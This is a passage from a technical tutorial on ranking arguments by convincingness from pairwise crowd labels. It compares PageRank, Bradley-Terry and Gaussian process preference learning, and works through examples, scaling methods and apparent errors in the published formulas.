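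Since the arrows lead from winners to losers, the surfer visits weak arguments more often, so a high score means that an argument is unconvincing. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, the scores are about 0.20 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.52 for C. Habernal and Gurevych included ties as links that the surfer can follow in either direction.

Gienapp and colleagues write that cycles were removed before this step. But Simpson and Gurevych list all 16,081 labelled pairs, including ties, as the source of the rankings, which suggests that the cycles were still there.

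PageRank discards some of the information in the labels. The surfer reaches an argument only through a random jump or through one of the argument's losses or ties. An argument with no losses or ties therefore gets the lowest possible score, whether it has beaten one other argument or thirty. PageRank also does not model how people choose, so its scores cannot be converted into the probability that a reader will prefer one argument to another.

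Finally, Habernal and Gurevych trained a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between classes from a long list of measured features, and a neural network that processes the words of a text in both directions. They trained each model once to pick the more convincing argument in a pair, and again to predict the PageRank score of a single argument.

Simpson and Gurevych criticise such pipelines for passing errors along. If MACE picks the wrong winner, PageRank gives both arguments distorted scores, and the final program learns to reproduce those scores as if they were exact. The two trained versions can also disagree, with one picking A over B while the other gives B the better score. MACE needs several votes on every pair, which adds to the cost.

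In *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness*, Potash, Ferguson and Hazen (2019) tested alternatives to several of these steps on 71,840 pairs of web passages from a Bing search feature. Five workers judged each pair, with no option to call a tie, and MACE combined their votes. The researchers then trained a neural network on PageRank scores, on win rates (the share of its comparisons that a passage won), or directly on the pairwise labels. They also tried giving less weight to labels that were uncertain under MACE. The table shows agreement with reference rankings on new topics, measured by Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

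| What the network learned from | All the data | Without sets containing a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank scores | 0.408 | 0.392 |
| Win rates | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Pairwise labels | 0.419 | 0.464 |
| Pairwise labels, weighted by confidence | 0.445 | 0.458 |

Win rates were a better target than PageRank scores, both with and without filtering. This may not hold for topics as large as those in UKPConvArg1, because the Bing data had only about four passages per query, and often just two. When a query has two passages, PageRank scores them at roughly one-third and two-thirds, while their win rates are 0 and 1.

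Removing cycles helped the network that learned directly from pairs, although it discarded 61% of the training pairs. Potash and colleagues dropped every passage in a set if any of its labels formed a cycle, so 61% is not the share of labels that were contradictory. The benefit was modest. Most test sets had only two passages, and for those a rise in τ from 0.419 to 0.464 means getting 73% of pairs right instead of 71%. Weighting the labels by confidence gave more than half of this gain without discarding any pairs.

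### Four small graphs

Simpson and Gurevych used four invented sets of labels to show how PageRank, an SVM and their own method, Gaussian process preference learning (GPPL), handle contradictions. They repeated each test 25 times, attaching the labels to different real arguments each time, and averaged the results. Their arrows point from the losing argument to the winning one, so a high PageRank score here means a convincing argument.

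In the graph without a cycle, argument 0 beats arguments 1 and 2, and nobody has compared arguments 3 and 4 with those three. The SVM still makes confident predictions for unconnected pairs such as 2 against 4. GPPL's predictions are less confident for pairs that nobody has judged.

The next graph has a cycle among arguments 0, 1 and 2, and separately argument 3 beats argument 4. PageRank and GPPL both give the three arguments in the cycle equal scores. But a surfer who enters the cycle can leave it only by a random jump, so PageRank ranks all three above argument 3, even though argument 3 has never lost. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, the scores are about 0.29 for each argument in the cycle, 0.08 for argument 3 and 0.04 for argument 4. Gienapp and colleagues warn about such traps, known as rank sinks. The SVM also prefers arguments 0 and 1 to argument 3, for no good reason, while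 GPPL slightly favours argument 3.

The graph with two cycles has four arguments. Argument 0 beats 1 and 3, and both of those beat 2, but 2 beats 0. PageRank gives about 0.33 to argument 0, 0.32 to argument 2 and 0.17 to each of the others. Argument 2 scores almost as high as argument 0 despite losing two of its three comparisons, because the only arrow out of argument 0 leads to it. GPPL gives the single conflicting label less weight than the two chains that contradict it. It picks much the same winners as the SVM, but with less certainty than in the graph without a cycle.

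For the last graph, Simpson and Gurevych added nine undecided labels to the graph without a cycle. Their PageRank and SVM programs could not use these labels, so the results of both methods stayed the same. GPPL's predictions became less confident, and argument 0's lead over the others shrank. Habernal and Gurevych had found a way to include ties in PageRank, so the limitation is not inherent in the method.

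These graphs show how the methods behave, but not how often the differences between them matter. UKPConvArg1 has labels for nearly every pair in a topic, so a few arguments are unlikely to form an isolated cycle as they do here. The problem is more serious for collectors who save money by leaving most pairs unlabelled.

### Fitting Bradley-Terry to all the votes

The Bradley-Terry model does not require a single verdict for each pair or a graph without cycles, because each judgement enters the maximum likelihood fit separately. If there are no ties, the best-fitting scores make each argument's expected number of wins over all its comparisons equal to its actual number. An argument that beat strong rivals therefore gets a higher score than one that beat weak rivals equally often.

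The Rao-Kupper formulas account for ties, using a threshold θ that sets how common they are. For the physical education pair, workers gave the first argument four wins and one tie. With θ = 1.5, the best-fitting estimate is that the first argument is about 6.7 times as strong as the second. A new judge would then prefer the first argument 82% of the time, call a tie 9% of the time and prefer the second 9% of the time. Without the tie, the four wins alone would make the first argument's estimated strength infinite.

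Infinite estimates are a general problem. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with four items. A and B have each beaten the other once, as have C and D, but A has also beaten C, and B has beaten D. Raising the scores of A and B by the same amount makes their wins over C and D more probable without changing the probabilities of the other results, so the estimated gap between the two pairs is infinite. A finite solution exists only if, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

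A single unbeaten argument violates this condition, and labels without cycles always leave at least one argument unbeaten. The cleaned pairs in UKPConvArgStrict therefore have no finite Bradley-Terry solution. Without the contradictions that the 2016 pipeline removed, the model cannot estimate how close two arguments are.

### A dummy opponent

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by adding an imaginary opponent, against which every item wins once and loses once. The fitting procedure then maximises

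Σ log P(each judgement) + λ Σ [ log P(argument beats dummy) + log P(dummy beats argument) ]

where λ is the weight of the imaginary results. Gienapp and colleagues use the same method for their argument scores. The dummy's own score can be fixed at any value, since changing it moves all the other scores by the same amount.

Suppose five judges compare A with B and all prefer A. Without the dummy, their unanimous verdict has a probability of 21% if the gap between the scores is 1, 78% if it is 3 and 97% if it is 5, so the best gap is infinite. Now set the dummy's score at 0 and λ at 1. A has five real wins and one imaginary win, and by symmetry the scores of A and B are s and −s. The predicted number of wins has to equal six:

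5 × P(A beats B) + 2 × P(A beats dummy) = 6

The solution is s = ln 3, or about 1.1. A then beats the dummy 75% of the time and B 90% of the time, and 5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.75 = 6. So five unanimous votes give A a score of about 1.1, B a score of about −1.1, and a 90% chance that the next judge also prefers A.

The 90% depends heavily on λ. Chen and colleagues report good results on their own data with λ from 0.1 to 10, but in this example λ = 0.1 gives 98% and λ = 10 gives 66%. The choice of λ matters less as votes accumulate. With λ = 1, fifty unanimous votes also give 98%.

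With λ = 1, the dummy is equivalent to a Bayesian prior. The imaginary win and loss multiply the probability of the labels by a bell-shaped curve for each argument, centred on the dummy's score, which makes extreme scores less likely. However, the procedure finds only the peak of the posterior, so it gives each argument a single score without showing how uncertain that score is.

The dummy also determines where the scores are centred. At the best-fitting scores, the arguments' average chance of beating the dummy is exactly 50%, however good or bad the texts are. Gienapp and colleagues nevertheless interpret the clustering of their scores around zero as a sign that most of the texts are mediocre.

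Bradley-Terry also avoids PageRank's odd rankings in the graphs with cycles. In the graph with one cycle, adding a dummy with λ = 1 puts the three arguments in the cycle at 0, argument 3 at 0.53 and argument 4 at −0.53. In the graph with two cycles, the model has a finite solution even without a dummy, with argument 0 at 0.53, arguments 1 and 3 at 0, and argument 2 at −0.53. These results follow the same pattern as GPPL's, so a formula for how people choose is enough to handle such contradictions sensibly, without a Gaussian process.

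### When this is enough

Bradley-Terry with a dummy is sufficient when judges have compared every argument that needs a score, and the comparisons connect them all. It is simple to fit, uses every vote, and can predict the result for two arguments that nobody has compared with each other.

The model fails when a new argument arrives. With no real comparisons, only the dummy affects the argument's score, which stays at 0 whether the text makes a careful case with evidence or contains only insults. An argument with only one or two comparisons has a similar problem, because the model cannot learn anything about it from arguments with similar wording.

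One remedy is to train a second program to predict Bradley-Terry scores from the text, but this brings back a pipeline, and the second program treats uncertain estimates as exact. Potash and colleagues avoid this by training directly on pairs. Their network calculates a score for each passage from its words, then converts the two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. It can score a passage that no judge has seen, but it gives only a single number, which doesn't show when the passage is unlike anything in the training data.

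## A single model that scores, ranks and predicts: Gaussian process preference learning

Gaussian process preference learning (GPPL) calculates an argument's score from its text and shows how uncertain that score is. Chu and Ghahramani introduced the method in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005), and Simpson and Gurevych adapted it to arguments. GPPL keeps the Thurstone-Mosteller formula for a judge's choice between two arguments and adds a prior under which arguments with similar text tend to have similar scores.

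The approach is still used outside argumentation. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes it as the standard model in many methods that search for a person's favourite option by asking for comparisons. In *LILO* (2025), a language model turns written feedback into pairwise labels, and a model of the same kind turns those labels into scores.

### From text to score

The model takes each argument as a list of numbers, called features. Simpson and Gurevych used 32,010 linguistic features, which describe properties such as the argument's words and word pairs, parts of speech, spelling, readability and sentiment. They added 300 features from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses, by averaging the embeddings of the argument's words.

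The score is a function f of these features. The effect of a feature may depend on its level or on the rest of the text, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each feature may be too simple. A Gaussian process allows for such effects because it does not fix the shape of f in advance. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the scores of any set of arguments jointly follow a normal distribution. Without any labels, every score has an expected value of zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the scores of two arguments with features x and x′, which determines how far evidence about one changes the estimate for the other.

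Simpson and Gurevych multiply together one factor for each of the D features:

k(x, x′) = k₁(|x₁ − x′₁| / l₁) × k₂(|x₂ − x′₂| / l₂) × … × k_D(|x_D − x′_D| / l_D)

A factor equals 1 when two arguments have the same value for that feature, and falls towards 0 as the values move apart. The length-scale l sets how quickly it falls. For each factor, the paper uses the Matérn 3/2 function, (1 + √3r)e^(−√3r), where r is the difference between the two values divided by l. A difference of half a length-scale gives a factor of 0.78, one length-scale gives 0.48 and two give 0.14.

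A feature with a very long length-scale hardly affects the kernel, so the length-scales show which features matter. Simpson and Gurevych tuned them to make the observed labels as probable as possible. On the topics where this tuning helped most, the length-scale for positive sentiment fell to 0.64 of its starting value, and the length-scale for very positive sentiment tripled. The model therefore relied more on positive sentiment and less on very positive sentiment.

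Tuning thousands of length-scales is slow, so a quicker method bases each one on the median difference between arguments on that feature. With so many features, the length-scales have to be long. If each of 32,310 features contributed a factor of 0.999, the product would be about 10⁻¹⁴, and a label on one argument would provide almost no information about any other. The formula in the 2018 paper divides the median by the number of features, which would make this problem worse, so anyone rebuilding the method should check the formula against the published code.

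Because of the kernel, the model also gives the same score to any two arguments with identical features. Averaged embeddings ignore word order, so with those features alone GPPL would score "Raffles was Farquhar's boss" and "Farquhar was Raffles's boss" the same. The linguistic features include word pairs, which differ between the two sentences.

### How noisy the labels are

With f_i as the score of argument i, the Thurstone-Mosteller formula becomes

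P(i ≻ j) = Φ( (f_i − f_j) / √2 )

Simpson and Gurevych fix the variance of the noise on each score at 1 and multiply the kernel by a scale parameter s, which sets the variance of the scores. When s is large, scores tend to lie far apart and the noise rarely changes which argument wins, but when s is small, the noise determines the outcome of most comparisons.

Suppose i and j are two arguments with unrelated texts, and one judge has preferred i to j. The chance that a second judge agrees is 53% if s is 0.1, 67% if s is 1 and 86% if s is 10. Simpson and Gurevych give s a broad prior and infer it along with the scores, so s is smaller when labels often contradict one another.

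The meaning of s changes in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019), which extends the method to individual judges. There the prior divides the kernel by s, so a larger s means noisier labels. The 2019 paper also sets the noise variance to 0.5, which removes the √2 and leaves Φ(f_i − f_j). As a result, s in the 2018 paper corresponds to 2/s in the 2019 paper. Copying s = 10 from the 2018 paper into the 2019 model would reduce the 86% above to 55%.

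Both versions assume fresh noise in every comparison. Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, shows why this matters. If three arguments have equal scores and the noise is fresh each time, the first beats both of the others with probability 1/4. If each argument instead has one noise value for all its comparisons, the probability is 1/3, because each of the three is equally likely to win. When Benavoli simulated 80 comparisons between room temperatures with shared noise, a model that assumed fresh noise fitted the noise as if it were real preferences and gave overconfident results.

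Arguments could cause the same problem. A comment may win most of its comparisons because of a good joke that the features don't capture. GPPL can then attribute the wins to the features it does have, and raise the scores of comments with similar features but no joke. Shared noise alone would not solve this, because it doesn't allow judges to contradict each other on the same pair, as they did on the Singapore arguments, so a fuller model would need both kinds of noise.

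### One label, three arguments

A small example shows how a label changes the scores. Arguments i, j and k each have a prior variance of 1, with s = 1. The texts of i and k are similar, so their scores have a prior correlation of 0.8, while j is unrelated to both. One judge prefers i to j, and nobody has judged k.

The judge's choice depends on the difference between the two perceived scores:

u = f_i + δ_i − f_j − δ_j

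Here δ_i and δ_j are the noise terms, and the judge picks i whenever u is above zero. The four terms in u are independent and each has variance 1, so u has variance 4 and standard deviation 2. If a normal variable with mean zero is known to be positive, its expected value is √(2/π), or 0.798, times its standard deviation. The label therefore raises the expected value of u from 0 to 1.596.

The next step is to divide this rise among the scores. When variables are jointly normal with mean zero, a change in u changes the expected value of another variable by the covariance of the two divided by the variance of u. The covariance with u is 1 for f_i, −1 for f_j and 0.8 for f_k, which is related to u only through f_i. This gives

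E[f_i] = 1.596 × 1/4 = 0.40

E[f_j] = 1.596 × (−1/4) = −0.40

E[f_k] = 1.596 × 0.8/4 = 0.32

The ranking is i, k, j, although k has no labels. The scores are still very uncertain after one label, as the standard deviation falls only from 1 to 0.92 for f_i and from 1 to 0.95 for f_k.

To predict whether i would beat j again, replace the noise terms with fresh ones and call the new difference u′. The two differences have the part f_i − f_j in common, which has variance 2, so their correlation is 2/4, or 0.5. If two normal variables with mean zero have correlation ρ, the chance that one is positive when the other is positive is

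1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.5 this is exactly 2/3. When k is compared with j, the covariance with u is 0.8 because k resembles i, plus 1 because j is in both comparisons. The correlation is 1.8/4, or 0.45, and the chance that k wins is about 0.65.

| Argument | Expected score | Chance of beating j |
|---|---|---|
| i, which beat j once | 0.40 | 67% |
| k, similar to i but never judged | 0.32 | 65% |
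| An argument unrelated to i and j, never judged | 0 | 58% |

The last row, calculated the same way, shows two reasons for k's advantage. About half of the advantage comes only from j having lost a comparison, which means j is probably weaker than average. The rest comes from k's similarity to i.

The probability that i wins the next comparison is 67%, which takes the second judge's noise into account. Leaving that noise out raises the correlation to 0.71 and gives a probability of exactly 75% that i has the higher score. An analyst should use the 75% to order the arguments and the 67% to predict the next vote.

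### Combining many labels

With many labels the scores depend on one another, and the posterior has no simple formula. Chu and Ghahramani looked for its peak, the most probable set of scores. At the peak, the score of any argument, judged or not, is a weighted sum of its similarities to the arguments in the training data:

f(x) = β₁k(x, x₁) + β₂k(x, x₂) + … + β_N k(x, x_N)

The weight β of a training argument adds up the effects of its labels. A win raises the weight and a loss lowers it, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. If the current scores put i ahead of j by 2, the model gives i a 92% chance of winning, so another win for i moves the scores only a little. A win for j moves them nearly twelve times as much in the other direction. A new argument gets a high score if it resembles arguments that have won more than expected.

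The peak isn't the same as the average. In the one-label example, the most probable scores are 0.36, −0.36 and 0.29, all slightly closer to zero than the averages, because the posterior is lopsided. Simpson and Gurevych approximate the whole posterior with a normal distribution instead of expanding around its peak. Their approximation gives every argument a mean score m and a variance, and every pair of arguments a covariance. Sorting the means gives the ranking. The prediction for a pair is

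P(i ≻ j) = Φ( (m_i − m_j) / √(2 + C_ii + C_jj − 2C_ij) )

where C_ii and C_jj are the variances of the two scores and C_ij is their covariance. In the 2019 version, the sum under the root starts from 1 instead of 2. The formula averages the judge's choice over all the scores that remain plausible, and it is exact if the posterior is normal. The logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model has no equivalent, which is why Simpson and Gurevych prefer the normal one.

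Uncertainty about the scores moves predictions towards 50%. If two arguments have scores of 0.8 and 0.2, known exactly, the first has a 66% chance of winning. If these are instead the means of two uncorrelated scores, each with a variance of 2, the chance falls to 60%. If the scores also have a covariance of 1.8, it rises to 65%. High covariance is typical of arguments with similar text. Their scores are probably wrong in the same direction, so the difference between them is more certain than either score.

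Under the same formula, a text unlike anything in the training data has kernel values close to zero, so the labels hardly affect its score. The expected score stays at about zero and the variance stays at about its full prior value, so the model's predictions about the text remain uncertain.

### What the single model replaces

GPPL replaces the separate steps of the 2016 pipeline with one model, which takes the raw labels and produces scores, rankings and pairwise predictions from a single posterior. These outputs are always consistent, because the argument with the higher mean score always has a predicted probability above 50% of being preferred in a direct comparison.

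Simpson and Gurevych compared GPPL with two simpler designs that also model the labels statistically. The first was a Gaussian process classifier, which joins the features of two arguments into one list and learns to predict the winner without scoring either argument. It was slightly more accurate than GPPL on clean pairs, but it cannot rank directly, and its predictions for different pairs might form cycles. Such a classifier can also give different answers when the two arguments swap places. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) describes the common remedy of training on both orders and averaging the two predictions, but this doubles the data.

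The second design first infers scores from the labels with the same likelihood as GPPL, then trains a support vector machine to predict those scores from the text. With noisy labels, its ranking was about as good as GPPL's. But as in other pipelines, the second step treats uncertain scores as exact, so a score based on one label counts as much as a score based on fifty. GPPL keeps the uncertainty and gives better-supported scores more influence over the scores of similar arguments.

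The 2018 version of GPPL does not record who gave each label, so a worker who clicks at random has as much influence as a careful one. MACE is designed to distinguish between them. GPPL's likelihood also has no separate outcome for a tie. It can use undecided labels as evidence that two scores are close, but unlike the Rao-Kupper model, it can't predict how often judges will call a tie.

GPPL also places arguments from every debate on one scale, although no judge has compared them across debates. Only the kernel connects the debates. If well-sourced arguments beat unsourced ones in thirty debates, the model will give high scores to well-sourced arguments in the next. The model can therefore rank arguments on a new topic without labels for that topic, but comparing an argument about Singapore with one about school sports assumes that the same features persuade people in both debates.

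### The case against a single score

GPPL assumes that one score per argument explains every choice. That score can combine several qualities if readers always weigh evidence, clarity and emotional force in the same proportions, as Benavoli points out for choices in general. But it does not show how much each quality contributed, and it fails if readers weigh evidence heavily in one comparison and clarity in the next. Their choices can then form genuine cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce.

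Chau and colleagues object to this assumption and replace it. Their alternative is easiest to see by rewriting GPPL as a model of pairs. Let g(i, j) be the strength of the preference for i over j. In GPPL this is f_i − f_j, and the covariance between the preferences in two pairs, (i, j) and (i′, j′), is

k(i, i′) + k(j, j′) − k(i, j′) − k(j, i′)

With this kernel, g(i, j), g(j, k) and g(k, i) always add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive and form a cycle. Chau and colleagues use products instead of sums:

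k(i, i′) × k(j, j′) − k(i, j′) × k(j, i′)

Swapping i and j still reverses the preference, but cycles are now possible. Each label also provides less information. In the one-label example, losing to i lowered j's chance of beating an unrelated argument from 50% to 42%. Under the product kernel, that chance stays at 50% because a label affects predictions only for pairs in which both arguments resemble the original two.

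Chau and colleagues tested the two kernels on four collections of results, none of them about arguments. They trained on 70% of the comparisons and predicted the rest. They also tested logistic regression, a simpler method that combines the features linearly.

| Results to predict | GP with a single score | GP that allows cycles | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests between chameleons | 51% | 78% | 71% |
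| Contests between lizards | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| American football, 2000 to 2018 | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Which paper cites which | 66% | 74% | 62% |

The model that allows cycles beat the single-score GP in every comparison, though the difference for lizards was not statistically significant. Chau and colleagues conclude that inconsistent preferences are common in real data, but their logistic regression results weaken that conclusion. They trained the regression on each pair in both orders, which makes the weights for the two items equal and opposite. It therefore also gives each item a single score, a weighted sum of its features, and cannot represent a cycle. Yet it was the best method on football and reached 71% on chameleons, where the single-score GP barely beat chance. At least 20 of the 27 percentage points between the two GPs on chameleons must therefore have a cause other than cycles,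 such as a poor fit to a small dataset.

Their simulations show more clearly when each model is suitable. The product kernel was generally more accurate, but the single-score model did better when the items had one true ranking and few comparisons were available. Both conditions often hold for arguments, since most of the crowd's clear judgements in UKPConvArg1 fit a single order and labels are expensive.

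A stricter test uses how often each option wins. Any model that gives each option a fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score implies strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, then i must beat k at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to make the same comparisons many times and found more violations than noise could explain. A mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent, often predicted the choices better than a single ordering.

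Some of these violations concerned which of two American cities has more inhabitants, a question with a single correct order. Inconsistent choices may therefore come from how the judge arrives at an answer, and don't prove that the property has several dimensions. People can also be more consistent individually than as a group. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 participants made no cycles when comparing ways to divide a budget, whereas random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. If the same is true of arguments, much of the inconsistency in pooled labels comes from differences between judges, which a model could represent by scoring the arguments separately for each judge.

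A single score can fit badly even when the preferences contain no cycle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part, and notes that cycles appear only when the cyclic part dominates. In the earlier example with ten judgements, A beat B and B beat C 80% of the time, so the Thurstone-Mosteller model predicted that A would beat C 95% of the time. If judges preferred A to C only 80% of the time, the order would still be A, B, C, but no set of scores would fit all three results. Departures from a single scale therefore distort the predicted probabilities before they change the ranking.

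Benavoli argues for modelling the likely causes of inconsistent choices, such as noise or several competing criteria, before giving up on scores. Scores are also practical for ranking arguments, because a model that allows cycles needs a further rule to break them before it can produce a ranking with a first and a last item. Such a model may be most useful as a check on GPPL. If it predicts held-out labels much better than GPPL does on the same arguments and features, GPPL's single ranking is leaving out something that judges care about.

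## Fitting the model to large collections

The example in the previous section had an exact answer because it involved only one label. With many labels, Bayes' rule still defines the posterior, but nobody can calculate it exactly. GPPL therefore needs an approximation, which determines how large a collection it can handle and how far to trust its uncertainty estimates.

### Why the posterior has no formula

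The posterior is the normal prior multiplied by one factor of Φ for each label, then divided by a constant Z that makes the total probability 1. Because Φ is S-shaped, the product is not a bell curve. It would be one if judges gave numerical ratings with normal noise, because each factor would then be a bell curve in the scores, and the product of bell curves is also a bell curve.

The constant Z is also hard to calculate. It is the probability, under the prior, that judges would give exactly the observed labels. This equals the probability that P correlated normal variables, one for each label, are all positive. For one label it is 1/2, and for two labels with correlation ρ it is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). There is no general formula for four or more labels, and UKPConvArgStrict has about 11,600 labels. The noise parameter s is unknown too, which adds another integral.

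Chu and Ghahramani originally used the Laplace approximation, which finds the peak of the posterior and fits a normal distribution to the curvature there. Expectation propagation instead approximates the posterior by adjusting the contribution of each label in turn, but it may never converge. Both methods invert a matrix of similarities between all N arguments, which takes on the order of N³ operations and N² memory. For a thousand arguments, each inversion takes on the order of a billion operations, or about a second on a current computer, and fitting repeats it many times. For 100,000 arguments, inversion takes a million times as many operations, and the matrix alone takes up 80 gigabytes.

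Without further approximations, the method's memory use also includes a term in P², where P is the number of pairs (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018). For 11,600 pairs, a P × P matrix takes about a gigabyte.

### Turning inference into optimisation

Variational inference approximates a posterior that is impossible to calculate exactly. The analyst chooses a family of manageable distributions and looks for the member q closest to the true posterior. In GPPL, q combines a normal distribution for the scores with a separate gamma distribution for s. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log q minus the log of the posterior. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

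The divergence contains Z, so the program cannot calculate it directly. But it can use the identity

log Z = L + KL(q ‖ posterior)

L = E_q[ log P(labels | scores) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Since log Z does not depend on q, raising L lowers the divergence from the posterior. The first term of L rewards distributions that make the labels probable, and the second penalises those far from the prior.

The first term is also a sum with one part per label. The sum over a random batch of labels, multiplied by P divided by the batch size, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the whole sum. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) uses this estimate to improve q without processing every label in each round.

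### Inducing points

Batches limit the number of pairs in each round, but every argument would still have its own row in the matrix. To avoid this, Simpson and Gurevych describe the score function by its values at M inducing points, with M much smaller than N. They group the feature vectors into M clusters with K-means++, an algorithm that spreads out its starting points, and use the centre of each cluster as an inducing point. Each centre is an average of feature vectors, so it usually doesn't correspond to any real text.

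The program keeps a mean score for each inducing point, in a list μ, and a covariance matrix S. It derives the scores of the actual arguments from these:

expected scores = Aμ, with A = K_NM K_MM⁻¹

K_MM contains the kernel values between inducing points, and K_NM contains those between arguments and inducing points. If there is a single inducing point with a score of 1, an argument whose kernel value with that point is 0.8 gets a score of 0.8. With several inducing points, the inverse of K_MM prevents two similar points from counting twice.

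The procedure could also optimise the positions of the points. Simpson and Gurevych (2019) decided against this because it either takes a lot of computation or removes the guarantee that the procedure converges.

### One round of fitting

The 2019 algorithm starts from random values and repeats the following steps.

It draws a random batch of P_i labelled pairs and codes each label y as 1 if the first argument won and 0 if the second did. It then replaces the S-shaped curve with its tangent at the current estimate:

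Φ(z) ≈ Φ(ẑ) + G(f − f̂)

Here f̂ is the current expected score of each argument in the batch, and ẑ is the expected difference for each pair after allowing for uncertainty. Each row of G contains the slopes for one pair, which are φ(ẑ) for the first argument, −φ(ẑ) for the second and 0 for the rest, where φ(ẑ) is the height of the standard bell curve at ẑ.

The algorithm treats each label as this straight line plus normal noise with variance Q. A straight line with normal noise combines with a normal prior to give a normal posterior, so the algorithm can now update the inducing points with matrix arithmetic:

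S_i⁻¹ = (1 − ρ_i) S_{i−1}⁻¹ + ρ_i ( E[s] K_MM⁻¹ + π_i AᵀGᵀQ⁻¹GA )

μ_i = S_i ( (1 − ρ_i) S_{i−1}⁻¹ μ_{i−1} + ρ_i π_i AᵀGᵀQ⁻¹ ( y − Φ(ẑ) + GAμ_{i−1} ) )

The inverse of S measures how precisely the model estimates the inducing scores. The first equation averages its old value with a new estimate made from the prior and the batch. The factor π_i = P/P_i scales up the batch's contribution, as if the whole collection resembled the batch. In the second equation, y − Φ(ẑ) is the difference between each label and its predicted probability.

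The step size ρ_i = (i + ε)^−r shrinks with each round i. With ε = 1 and r = 0.9, the values Simpson and Gurevych used for simulated data, the new estimate has a weight of 54% in the first round, 12% in the tenth and 1.6% in the hundredth. Early rounds can therefore correct a bad starting point, and later ones average out the differences between batches. The slopes and scores depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between them a few times within each round.

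Finally it updates s, which divides the kernel in the 2019 version:

E[s] = (α₀ + M/2) / (β₀ + ½ tr( K_MM⁻¹(S + μμᵀ) ))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and α₀ and β₀ are the parameters of the prior on s. If the labels have pushed the inducing scores far apart, the denominator is large and the estimate of s falls. Because s is re-estimated in every round, the model can correct a bad initial estimate of the noise before it has processed all the labels.

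The earlier example with arguments i, j and k shows how accurate one update is. Argument i beat j once, and nobody judged k, whose text is similar to i's. Before the label, every probability of i winning was equally likely, which corresponds to a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. After one win, the method's formula for the noise gives Q = (2 × 1)/3², or 2/9. The slope φ(0) is 0.399. If each argument serves as its own inducing point and the update takes a full step, the scores are 0.37 for i, −0.37 for j and 0.30 for k, compared with exact values of 0.40, −0.40 and 0.32.

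### Errors in the printed formulas

One of two problems in coding the method from the 2019 paper is its formula for the slope in G, Φ(ẑ)(1 − Φ(ẑ))(2y − 1), which also appears in the version in the journal *Machine Learning*. The factor Φ(ẑ)(1 − Φ(ẑ)) has the form of the derivative of the logistic curve, not of Φ. For an even contest it gives 0.25 instead of 0.399, so in the example i would rise only to 0.31.

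The factor 2y − 1 is a more serious error because it reverses the slope whenever the second argument wins. The surprise y − Φ(ẑ) is then negative too, so the two minus signs cancel. If i had lost to j, the printed formula would still have raised i's score to 0.31. The factor does no harm if the program always lists the winner first. The experiments may not have this fault, since published code often differs from a paper's formulas. For comparison, PyTorch's published code for the same kind of likelihood computes its gradient from the normal density.

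The other problem concerns predictions for new arguments. Their expected scores are K_*M K_MM⁻¹μ, where K_*M contains the kernel values between the new arguments and the inducing points. Their covariance should be

C_* = K_**/E[s] + K_*M K_MM⁻¹ ( S − K_MM/E[s] ) K_MM⁻¹ K_*Mᵀ

The paper does not divide the first term, the kernel values among the new arguments, by E[s]. Suppose E[s] is 0.5 and a new argument has the same features as an inducing point whose score has a variance of 0.6. The new argument's score should also have a variance of 0.6, but the printed formula gives 1 − 2 + 0.6 = −0.4, and a variance cannot be negative.

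### What a round costs

According to the 2019 paper, each round takes on the order of P_i M² + P_i² M + M³ operations and P_i M + M² + P_i² memory. Neither expression contains N or P. With 500 inducing points (M) and 200 pairs per batch (P_i), the three terms in the operation count are 50, 20 and 125 million. Doubling the number of inducing points multiplies the total by about 6.4, while doubling the batch size multiplies it by only about 1.6.

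The total computation can still grow with the number of pairs, even though each round takes a constant amount. Going through 11,600 pairs once takes 58 batches of 200, and a million pairs would take 5,000 batches. The method may converge before it has processed every pair, and multiple computers can process batches in parallel, but a larger and more varied collection may also need more inducing points.

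In 2018, Simpson and Gurevych measured running times on samples of different sizes from UKPConvArgStrict, using 300 word-embedding features, 100 inducing points and batches of 200. Running time rose very little as they added arguments, but it rose steeply when they used neither inducing points nor batches. SVI was faster than that version even with 100 arguments, when there were as many inducing points as arguments, so the batches alone saved time. They describe the method as suitable for at least tens of thousands of arguments, which is reasonable given the computation required per round, but the corpus limited this test to about a thousand.

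The number of features had a much larger effect. Fitting took far longer with all 32,310 features than with 300, because each kernel value is a product with one factor per feature. For 500 inducing points there are about 125,000 distinct kernel values, which need about 4 billion factors with the full set and 37 million with the small one. The M³ term takes only 125 million operations, so with the full set most of the work is in comparing texts, and SVI does not reduce the number of features.

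### Choosing the settings

| Setting | Value used | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing points | 500 | Represents differences between arguments in more detail, but soon dominates the cost |
| Pairs per batch | 200 in 2018; 1,000 for simulated data in 2019 | Makes each update less erratic, but slower |
| Forgetting rate r | 0.9 for simulated data in 2019 | Shrinks the steps sooner, so later batches count for less |
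| Length-scales | Median difference on each feature, or optimised | Extends the influence of each label to less similar arguments |

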